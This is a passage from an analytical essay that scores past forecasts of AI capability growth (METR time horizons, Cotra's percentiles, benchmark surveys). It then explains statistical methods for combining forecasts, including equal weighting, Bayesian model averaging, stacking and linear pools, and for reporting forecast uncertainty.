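The enlarged suite probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is almost the same on both suites, at 56 and 60 minutes in METR's comparison. If the enlarged suite inflated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by as much as it raised GPT-5's, the figure on the original suite would still be nearly eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the trend would reach about 5.5 hours by February 2026, just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But it is unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was underestimated that much while Claude Opus 4.6's was overestimated, because Kwa and colleagues found that errors in different systems' horizons are highly correlated, since a suite with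 unusually easy tasks raises them all.

METR's range for the doubling time, 162 to 223 days, implies a horizon of about 3 to 4.5 hours for February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6's entire interval lies above that. But METR's range is a confidence interval for a growth rate, not a prediction interval for one system. A random walk with annual shocks of 0.8 doublings gives an interval of ±1.7 doublings after one year, which would have put the upper limit at about 10 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is also above this limit, but not by much.

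Forecasts based on more recent data did better. The revised paper reports a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 systems alone. Extrapolating that rate gives a time horizon of between five and six hours for February 2026, near the lower end of the measured range. Kwa and colleagues also calculated when a one-month horizon would arrive if the 2024–2025 trend continued, and put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. They had low confidence in this forecast because it used data from only seven leading systems.

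Some people who expected faster progress were wrong. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled having found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, with a horizon of eight hours by that month as one possible result. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours on the suite METR was using. A forecast of eight hours would have been too high by a factor of 3.5, nearly as large as the error in the seven-month trend six months later.

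By November 2026, when the seven-month trend implies tasks of about eight hours, the gap between the trend and the measurements had probably widened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly five times as long as the trend implies, although METR measured it on a newer suite with much longer tasks.

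### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is easier to score because it came with percentiles. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster.

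Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours the next month. In March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the exact 12-hour figure literally and also relied on other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

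If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast. January's median was too low, but the range around it looks reasonable, since a result at or above the 80th percentile should happen one time in five. The March guess may turn out too high. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months, until April 2027. However, better systems may exist that METR has not measured, and the year is not over.

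The spread between Cotra's percentiles corresponds to a standard error of about 0.84 doublings. The random walk with shocks of 0.8 doublings gives a standard error of 0.86 for a one-year forecast, so Cotra's judgment-based forecast was about as uncertain as the one from the formula.

A shorter-range forecast seems to have done well. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The prediction came from a line relating horizons to overall capability scores, fitted to 14 reasoning systems. METR published its measurement in May, but its suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so a more exact comparison is impossible. This forecast was also easier than one made a year ahead, because Claude Mythos already existed and had scores on other tests.

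### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

Two sets of benchmark forecasts from around the beginning of 2025 have known outcomes. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress over the year. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated its forecasts from data.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods in a backtest. They sorted 38 systems into four groups by release date and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. Predicting the scores of leading systems from release date alone gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. A two-step method reduced this to 9.5 points. It fits a straight line from release date to a system's Elo rating, which comes from users' choices between pairs of answers, and then an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score.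 The same two steps with compute in place of release date gave the largest error, 19.7 points.

The best method, with an error of 8.2 points, used a summary of many benchmark scores instead of the Elo rating. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo method for their forecasts because ratings were available for almost all leading systems. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

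The table compares the best results Epoch AI recorded for 2025 with the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 and Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
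| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were good for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 system, and the correct answer was much higher still. Both sets of forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Few participants explained their Cybench forecasts, but some who did relied on the benchmark's apparent difficulty instead of extending its trend. Others expected companies not to report high scores, because these would suggest that their systems could carry out cyberattacks.

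The extrapolation missed by a large margin on RE-Bench partly because Pimpale and colleagues had only results obtained without much work on the tools and instructions around the systems. Systems score higher when developers improve these, so the team warned that its forecast might be too low. It also warned that most of its data predated reasoning systems, which might progress faster.

According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that training compute could predict average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. That result describes a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs, so it does not measure how well anyone can forecast today's agents.

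The survey's forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch AI now estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

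The participants were mostly recruited through X and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half scored about as well as those who expected it later, which suggests that people with such early expectations don't always overestimate progress.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which nobody can score yet because none has arrived. According to Lifland and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all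 tasks before 2028.

The group's model can be checked against METR's figures. Kokotajlo's version had given the 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance. If the group has read the figures correctly, the model's central forecast was too low and its range was probably too narrow. The group's change of mind doesn't show that the earlier dates were wrong.

However, the outcome is also an estimate. METR's range for Anthropic's total speed-up is 1.3-fold to threefold, and the model would have missed by much less if the true value were near the low end.

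The group's older scenario, AI 2027, forecast the speed-up more accurately than its later model, even though the later model had more data behind it. By the group's own calculation, the present speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

### Errors of direction and errors of width

Forecasts have an error of direction if outcomes tend to fall on one side of them, and an error of width if outcomes fall outside their intervals more often than they should. A forecaster can correct an error of direction by changing the curve or shifting the center, but needs to widen the interval to correct an error of width, even if the center is right.

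The forecast for RE-Bench was too slow, but its interval was wide enough to include the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI systems to match human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Systems passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date. However, the interval spanned almost eight years, which makes it hard to use for planning.

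The forecasts missed in both directions. Forecasts of time horizons that relied on the long-run trend were too low, as were forecasts of AI revenue and of scores on Cybench and OSWorld. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were too high, and the survey was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. These results suggest that growth rates estimated for 2019 to 2025 were too low for the period that followed, for reasons that remain uncertain. They are not enough to show that AI forecasts are generally too cautious.

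There is less evidence on the width of forecast intervals, because many forecasts didn't include one. The survey results, for example, are medians. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for RE-Bench contained the outcome, and Cotra's January range may still contain its outcome. METR's range for the doubling time and the AI Futures Project's distribution did badly. Both assumed a particular model of progress, although the AI Futures Project let its model's parameters vary.

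Even a perfect record on a few forecasts would be weak evidence that a forecaster's 95% intervals are well calibrated. If five outcomes were independent, intervals with 95% coverage would contain all five 77% of the time, but intervals with only 75% coverage would still do so 24% of the time.

The outcomes are also far from independent. The same jump to 12 hours counted against both METR's extrapolation and Cotra's forecast, and both sets of benchmark forecasts share three outcomes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. If the forecast errors on those benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five errors would give about as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent ones. The 6,391 forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's test also overlap, but they cover 53 different histories,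 whereas the AI forecasts cover one history over about two years.

People are also more likely to revisit a forecast after a surprise. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both wrote their revisions because events had moved faster than they expected, so a collection of such posts will overstate how often forecasts fail. The AI Digest survey avoids most of this problem because participants answered a fixed list of questions before anyone knew the outcomes, and Epoch AI reported how every question turned out.

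## Combining several models

A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is right can combine the forecasts of several. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the real figure. Averaging works well when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but much less well when every forecaster makes the same mistake.

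### What averaging two forecasts gains

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. The combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the other gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

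w²·σ₁² + (1 − w)²·σ₂² + 2·w·(1 − w)·ρ·σ₁·σ₂

With equal variances σ² and equal weights, this simplifies to

σ²·(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two forecasts with the same error variance, σ², halves that variance if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance, which makes the typical error about 2.5% smaller. Adding more forecasts of the same kind doesn't help much, because the average of m forecasts has variance σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With a correlation of 0.9, even a thousand forecasts would leave about 90% of a single forecast's variance.

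Averaging also does nothing about a shared bias. If both forecasts are two doublings too low on average, so is their mean.

Averaging two misspecified or imprecise curves can reduce forecast error if the curves fail for different reasons. In the thirty-system example with the gentle bend, the typical error in year 9 was 2.8 doublings for the straight line, mostly from bias, and 1.9 for the quadratic, entirely from noise. Their equal-weight average has half the line's bias and about half the quadratic's extra noise, and its typical error is 1.7, smaller than either. With 120 systems, the quadratic is much more precise, and its typical error (0.9) is smaller than that of the average (1.5). Averaging is most useful when there are too few data to show which curve is better, as is usual for capability trends.

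### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If one forecast is more accurate, it should get more weight. The weight that minimizes the variance is

w* = (σ₂² − ρ·σ₁·σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·ρ·σ₁·σ₂)

Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 1 and 1.2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best combination puts a weight of 0.68 on the better forecast and has an error variance of 0.87. Equal weights give 0.91, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone, so they capture about 70% of the possible gain without requiring estimates of the error sizes or their correlation.

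In practice, analysts have to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors, and combinations with estimated weights often do worse than simple averages. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), explain it by treating the estimated weight as random. If the weight is independent of the two forecasts, its randomness adds

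var(w) · var(y₁ − y₂)

to the variance of the combination, where y₁ and y₂ are the forecasts. Using a fixed weight of one half instead of w* costs (w* − ½)² · var(y₁ − y₂). Equal weights therefore win whenever the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half.

In the example, that distance is 0.18, and the standard error of a weight estimated from n past outcomes is about 0.84/√n. The analyst therefore needs about 23 independent outcomes to break even. A forecaster of AI capabilities has far fewer, and the relative accuracy of the forecasts may change while more accumulate.

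The analyst usually estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased, and that it may be less accurate than either one.

Equal weights can also be risky. If the correlation in the example rises to 0.9, the simple average has a variance of 1.15, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. The optimal weights become 1.29 and −0.29, so the worse forecast serves only to correct the better one. Few analysts would trust a negative weight estimated from a handful of outcomes.

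The differences between weighting schemes are often too small to matter. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), standard accuracy tests cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because sampling noise in the underlying models can hide even large differences due to the weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a comparison in which the best schemes adjusted their weights to past data very little or not at all.

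### Evidence from other fields

The largest test of combination is the M4 competition, which compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 time series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M4 Competition*, 2020). *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, was almost 10% more accurate than the organizers' benchmark, which was itself a combination. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights from a trained algorithm. Estimated weights can evidently improve accuracy when there are 100,000 series to learn from. Simple schemes were still competitive. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point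 forecasts.

The two most accurate methods in the M4 competition also had 95% intervals that contained close to 95% of the actual values. Hyndman had found much lower coverage for exponential smoothing, but forecasters can avoid overly narrow intervals when they can check them against thousands of similar series.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams submitted weekly forecasts of deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into one forecast, called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 556,050 predictions from 28 models, covering 79 weeks and 55 locations. The ensemble was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. The accuracy of individual models varied a good deal over time and between places, so a health department would have taken a larger risk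 by relying on one of them.

Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed result in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*. They compared 11 models on 133 weekly forecasts of virus levels in sewage, fitting each model to only the latest ten weeks of data. Equal-weight ensembles did best at forecasting three and four weeks ahead, especially nationally and in the Midwest and West. Single standard models did best in most regions at one and two weeks. Even four weeks is a very short forecast by the standards of AI timelines.

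A combination doesn't need many models. In the formula for m equally good forecasts, combining two achieves half of the possible reduction in variance, and combining three achieves two-thirds. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, tested ten models and eight ensembles on two large retail sales datasets. The ensembles consistently improved forecasts, especially probabilistic ones, and combining two or three models was often enough to achieve nearly the best results.

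The most useful evidence on prediction intervals comes from forecasts of hard drive failures. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, forecast how many drives of each type would fail at the storage company Backblaze. They mixed 21 forecasters in a quarterly test over 34 quarters and 31 forecasters in a yearly test over nine years. The best single forecaster's 95% intervals contained the outcome 82% of the time in the quarterly test and 73% in the yearly one. The 95% intervals from two kinds of mixture contained it between 88% and 91% of the time. One mixture always weighted its forecasters equally. The other gave more weight to forecasters that had assigned a high probability to recent outcomes, then redistributed a quarter of the total weight equally among all forecasters.

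Combining the forecasts produced nearly all the improvement in accuracy, and adjusting the weights added very little. Switching to whichever forecaster had the best record so far did worse than using the single best forecaster throughout.

The mixtures' intervals were still too narrow. In a separate test on the drive types with the most data, Amer and Long found that adding good and bad years to their statistical model raised coverage from 44% to 92%. They did not run the mixtures on the same test, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the mixtures' results. Still, a forecaster who knows of a missing source of variation should model it directly rather than rely on mixing to compensate.

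All these studies had many repeated outcomes from roughly stable settings. The COVID-19 forecasts, for example, covered 79 weeks and 55 places. AI forecasters have only one history to work from, and the outcomes they care about most are years away and will happen once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The studies therefore support combining models as a sensible default, but AI forecasters can't use them to determine what coverage to expect.

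One reason for combining models does apply to AI trends. Wang and colleagues explain that combinations help when trends break, because some models adapt faster than others. A line fitted to METR's data since 2019 adapts slowly to the faster growth since 2024, while a line fitted only to recent data adapts quickly but would overreact to a temporary burst. Averaging the two hedges between these errors. If growth then speeds up again, both lines will be too low, and so will their average.

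### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Bayesian model averaging chooses the weights by treating the identity of the correct model as an unknown. The analyst gives each model a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the data, averaged over the prior for the model's parameters. The analyst then rescales the results to sum to one and uses them as the weights.

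This is reasonable if one of the models is correct. If they are all wrong, the weight still tends to end up on a single model. Let D₁ and D₂ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two models at their pseudo-true parameters, so that the smaller value belongs to the model closer to reality. With n independent observations and equal priors, the ratio of the weights is approximately

w₁/w₂ ≈ e^(n·(D₂ − D₁))

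The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly than n. If the first model is closer by 0.01 per observation, its weight is 2.7 times the other's after 100 observations and about 22,000 times after 1,000. The added observations make the analyst surer that the first model is the less wrong of the two, but that model does not become more accurate.

Bayesian model averaging can give nearly all the weight to one of two equally wrong models. Suppose that a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%. If the models start with equal weight, each head multiplies the ratio of the first model's weight to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the ratio is about 58. After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷. Both results are ordinary for a fair coin, but in the second case the small chance excess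 of heads moves the combined forecast to almost exactly 60% heads, while an equal mixture of the two models would give the correct 50%.

Yuling Yao and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2018, applying an older method called stacking to Bayesian forecasts. Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best, by maximizing

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ) )

Here pₖ is model k's probability for a left-out result, as in Moss's leave-one-out score, and the weights wₖ are zero or more and add to one. Bayesian model averaging scores each model separately, while stacking scores the mixture, so under stacking a poor model can keep its weight if it corrects the others' errors. In the coin example, stacking gives the 60% model a weight of 0.75 after the 100 tosses and 0.525 after the 10,000. The weights approach the correct equal split as data accumulate.

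The drive study tested Bayesian model averaging with equal priors. When the method used one set of weights for the whole fleet, its accuracy score was slightly below the best single forecaster's, and the equal mixture's score was far above both. When it used separate weights for each type of drive, its 95% intervals contained the actual value 84% of the time in the quarterly test and 77% in the yearly one, only a little better than the best single forecaster's.

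The same tendency could affect a capability forecast that combines Moss's four curves for METR's data. The curves' leave-one-out scores differed by up to about 6 points. An analyst who exponentiated those scores to get weights would give the best curve about 400 times the weight of the worst. With twice as much data and the same difference per result, the ratio would be about 160,000 to 1. Bayesian model averaging uses a different score, but exponentiating it has the same effect.

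Stacking avoids this mistake, but it can't show which curve will extrapolate best. Moss's curves nearly coincide within the range of the data, so almost any set of weights would score about the same. To learn weights for a three-year forecast, the analyst would need many past three-year forecasts with known outcomes. Without them, equal weights are easier to defend.

### Pooling whole distributions

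Combining central dates or levels does not produce an interval. For that, a forecaster can use a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probability distributions:

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(y)

If model k has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the pool has mean μ = Σₖ wₖ·μₖ and variance

Σₖ wₖ·σₖ² + Σₖ wₖ·(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. Pooling helps with misspecification because a single model's interval leaves out this disagreement.

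If the individual forecasts are well calibrated, the linear pool is usually too wide. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first quantity and another knows the second, and each correctly reports a variance of 1 for the part they don't know. The average of their two means has an error variance of only 0.5, because it uses information from both. But the linear pool has an average variance of 1.5, three times too large, and its 95% intervals contain the outcome more than 99% of the time.

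Averaging quantiles gives a narrower result. The forecaster averages the 10th percentiles, then the 20th percentiles, and so on, as Zanotti did for sales. For bell-shaped distributions, the combined standard deviation is the average of the individual ones, so disagreement about the mean doesn't widen the result. This suits forecasters who are each calibrated, but it is a poor choice when they disagree because nobody knows the shape of the trend.

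Model-based AI forecasts usually have intervals that are too narrow, and the extra width of a linear pool partly corrects this, as it did for the drives. However, the drive mixtures' 95% intervals were still too narrow and contained too few outcomes, while the equal mixture's 50% intervals were too wide, containing 67% of outcomes in the quarterly test and 58% in the yearly one.

The benefit of pooling forecasts depends on disagreement between them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a family of proper scoring rules, if all the forecasts are equally good on average, the best weights maximize the expected disagreement between them. Adding a mediocre forecast based on different evidence can therefore improve a pool more than adding another good one of the same kind.

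### Pooling the time-horizon dates

Moss's forecasts are a convenient test case because Moss applies several curves to the same data with the same item response model. The table pools the linear, quadratic and power-law curves with equal weights, treating each curve's dates as normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the width of Moss's 95% interval divided by 3.92.

| Time horizon reached | Standard deviation, linear curve alone | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation | Share of variance between curves |
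|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 years | March 2028 | 0.5 years | 47% |
| 125 years | 0.6 years | about the start of 2031 | 1.4 years | 62% |

For the 125-year horizon, the pooled standard deviation is more than twice that of the linear curve. The pool's 95% interval spans five years, from about May 2028 to May 2033, compared with 28 months for the linear curve. Most of the pooled variance comes from disagreement between the curves, so a forecaster who reported only one curve would leave out the largest known source of uncertainty. This disagreement accounts for a smaller share of the variance for the one-month horizon because the curves have had less time to diverge.

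Equal weights put two-thirds of the pool's weight on accelerating growth, because two of the three curves bend upwards, and those two give similar dates. Giving half the weight to the straight line and a quarter to each of the others would move the mean to about May 2031. Adding another accelerating curve would move it in the other direction. Choosing which curves to include is a judgment about how likely each kind of growth is, and the forecaster should make it deliberately. Moss did so in one illustration, imagining a forecaster who believes that growth is accelerating and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. For 80% success on a randomly chosen task, that gives a mean date of about April 2031.

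Under the saturating curve, the time horizon almost never reaches either threshold. An average that includes "never" has no finite value, so a pool that includes this curve has neither a mean nor a standard deviation. Dropping the curve fixes this but assumes that growth will not level off before reaching the thresholds, even though the curve fits the existing data about as well as the others.

Probabilities and some quantiles can still be calculated. If the saturating curve gets a quarter of the weight and never reaches a 125-year horizon, the combined probability of reaching that horizon cannot exceed 75% by any date. The median, which is the date by which the combined probability reaches 50%, still exists, but the 80th percentile does not.

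| Weight on the saturating curve | Reached by the end of 2030 | Reached by the end of 2033 | Median date | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | over 99% | November 2030 | 0% |
| 10% | 48% | 90% | February 2031 | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 75% | October 2031 | 25% |

The median moves by less than a year, but the chance of waiting beyond 2033 rises from almost nothing to one in four, which a reader who saw only the median would miss. Early measurements barely constrain a ceiling, so the data give little basis for choosing this curve's weight, and the probability of no crossing is mainly the forecaster's own judgment.

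### When the models share an error

In 1995 the statistician David Draper used oil price forecasts to show how badly a group of models can fail together. In the early 1980s, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum ran ten leading models of the world oil market under twelve sets of assumptions. Under the forum's main set, the forecasts for 1986 were far above the actual price, which fell to about $13 a barrel. Averaging the forecasts would not have helped, because all ten were too high. Draper argued that a forecast should include uncertainty about the assumptions fed into the models as well as about which model is right.

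Moss's curves also share the same METR results, the same assumed relation between human time and difficulty, and the same human completion times, which Moss treats as exact. If those times had the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the linear curve's dates would move by about five months, and the other curves' dates would move in the same direction. The disagreement between the curves, and therefore the width of the pool, would not reveal this error.

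Many other AI forecasts depend on the same METR measurements. METR's own extrapolation and the S-curve in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), the first version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, both use them, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 started from them. The AI Futures Project's model has a different structure, but METR notes that it is highly sensitive to how the time horizon will grow. These forecasts disagree about the future, but an error in METR's long tasks would affect all of them.

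Only a handful of detailed quantitative models forecast when AI will reach advanced capabilities, and their builders read and respond to one another's work. The COVID-19 forecasters also shared information, since all but four of the evaluated models used reported case counts, but there were many more forecasters. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models and more than 90 teams by May 2022.

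*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is more optimistic about combining methods. It describes expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and argues that their common shift towards earlier dates is therefore stronger evidence. The methods do differ, and a survey would not repeat a coding error in a model. However, survey respondents and prediction-market traders see the same benchmark charts and published forecasts as the people who build models, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors of twenty forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the average forecast is only as precise as the average of 1.4 independent ones. The paper also concludes that the field relies on a narrow set of methods, and recommends bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and others who might challenge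 shared assumptions.

Forecasts based on different measurements would add more to a pool than another curve fitted to METR's data. Naam, for example, used figures on real work at OpenAI and Google, although these come from AI developers and cover a short period.

A forecaster can also allow for shared error by adding its variance to the pool's. If the error shared by all of Moss's curves were typically one year, the pooled standard deviation for the 125-year horizon would rise from 1.4 to about 1.7 years. The one-year figure is only an illustration. A better one has to come from the errors of past forecasts, such as Farmer and Lafond's record of 53 technologies, or from the forecaster's judgment, because the curves can't be used to estimate the error they share.

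## How to report uncertainty in a capability forecast

A reader who sees only a pooled date and an interval cannot tell which curves the forecaster combined, why each got its weight, or how much of the interval's width comes from judgment. Statisticians and social scientists have suggested several ways to give readers this information.

### What to publish besides the interval

Forecasters usually choose a curve after looking at the data, then calculate the interval as if they had known the curve all along. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) discusses why intervals tend to be too narrow and uses an example to show how much depends on specifying the model carefully. *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (Chatfield, 1995) extends the criticism of this habit to statistical inference in general, which traditionally assumes that the analyst knew the model's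 form in advance.

The thirty-system example with the gentle bend shows how much a model search can matter. Suppose an analyst tests for a t² term and reports the quadratic's 95% confidence interval if the term is significant, and the straight line's if it isn't. With the gentle bend, the reported interval contains the real height in year 9 only about 30% of the time. If the trend is really straight, it does so about 92% of the time. Always keeping the t² term would give 95% in both cases, but the interval would be much wider.

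A forecaster who followed Chatfield would list every curve, start date and selection of systems they tried, including the ones they rejected, and state the rule they used to choose. They would also compare the forecast interval with the method's errors on later data. In the self-published *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) proposes widening intervals according to the number of specifications tried. Saks expected a test of one forecast to widen its interval at least 2.3-fold, but it widened only 1.285-fold.

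The economist Charles Manski objects to "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples is a 2010 US Congressional Budget Office estimate, given without a range, that health-care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, so he recommends first reporting what follows from weak assumptions and then showing how much each stronger one narrows the answer.

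For the thirty-system example, a report in this style could use the earlier limits on curvature, which take the level and pace at the end of the data as known. For year 9, it would give a single number if the pace never changes again, a range of ±0.75 doublings if the pace changes no faster than before, and a range of ±11 doublings if it may change fifteen times as fast. Readers would decide which assumption they believe. Manski doesn't require probabilities for the assumptions, and he discusses decision rules that work without them, such as choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

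In a multiverse analysis, which the psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, the analyst repeats the whole analysis for every combination of defensible choices and publishes all the results. A time-horizon forecast, for example, might use two task sets, three success curves, two treatments of human completion times, three start dates and four growth curves, which would produce 144 forecasts. The forecaster would publish the full spread and show which choice changes the forecast date most.

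Parts of a multiverse analysis already exist for METR's data. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis vary the measurement, while Moss varies the growth curve. A full multiverse analysis would combine these variations.

The share of the 144 forecasts that fall before some date is not a probability. Splitting one modeling choice into five slightly different versions would change the share without adding any evidence, and all 144 forecasts could be wrong. A multiverse analysis shows how sensitive a forecast is to these choices, but turning it into a probability distribution requires weighting the forecasts.

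### What forecasters publish now

In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of its time horizon estimates. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because the errors in their estimates are correlated, but Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care about a 10% or 20% lead.

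The note also warns against treating a 50% horizon as the length of task that people can hand over to an AI system. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite.

The note is less complete about forecasting, since it gives 2030 as the year when the long-run trend reaches a working month but includes no range. It does include the fact that changing d, the difficulty parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Readers of METR's chart would benefit from seeing some version of that 22-year range beside the error bars, which show only how the measurements vary.

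*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in which METR introduced its enlarged task suite, explains that the interval for the doubling time describes how the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new suites overlap substantially, so the fact that the new doubling time falls inside the old interval is only weak reassurance. A forecast should name the version of the suite it uses. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks.

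The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios without probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that does not represent the OECD's official views, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possibilities for 2030:

- If progress stalls, AI systems do a range of tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support.
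- If progress slows, they do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- If progress continues, they do many professional tasks on computers that might take a person a month.
- If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule out any of the four. The five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* fall into similar groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

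Scenarios like these help a government check whether a plan would work in very different futures. But a reader cannot tell whether the chance of stalling is 2% or 40%, and nobody will be able to score the forecast in 2030, because almost any outcome fits one of the four. Scenarios also go out of date. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and its first scenario keeps capabilities roughly where they were then. By November 2026, the best systems could finish software tasks that take people about a working week, so the first scenario no longer describes software work, although a plateau starting now is still possible.

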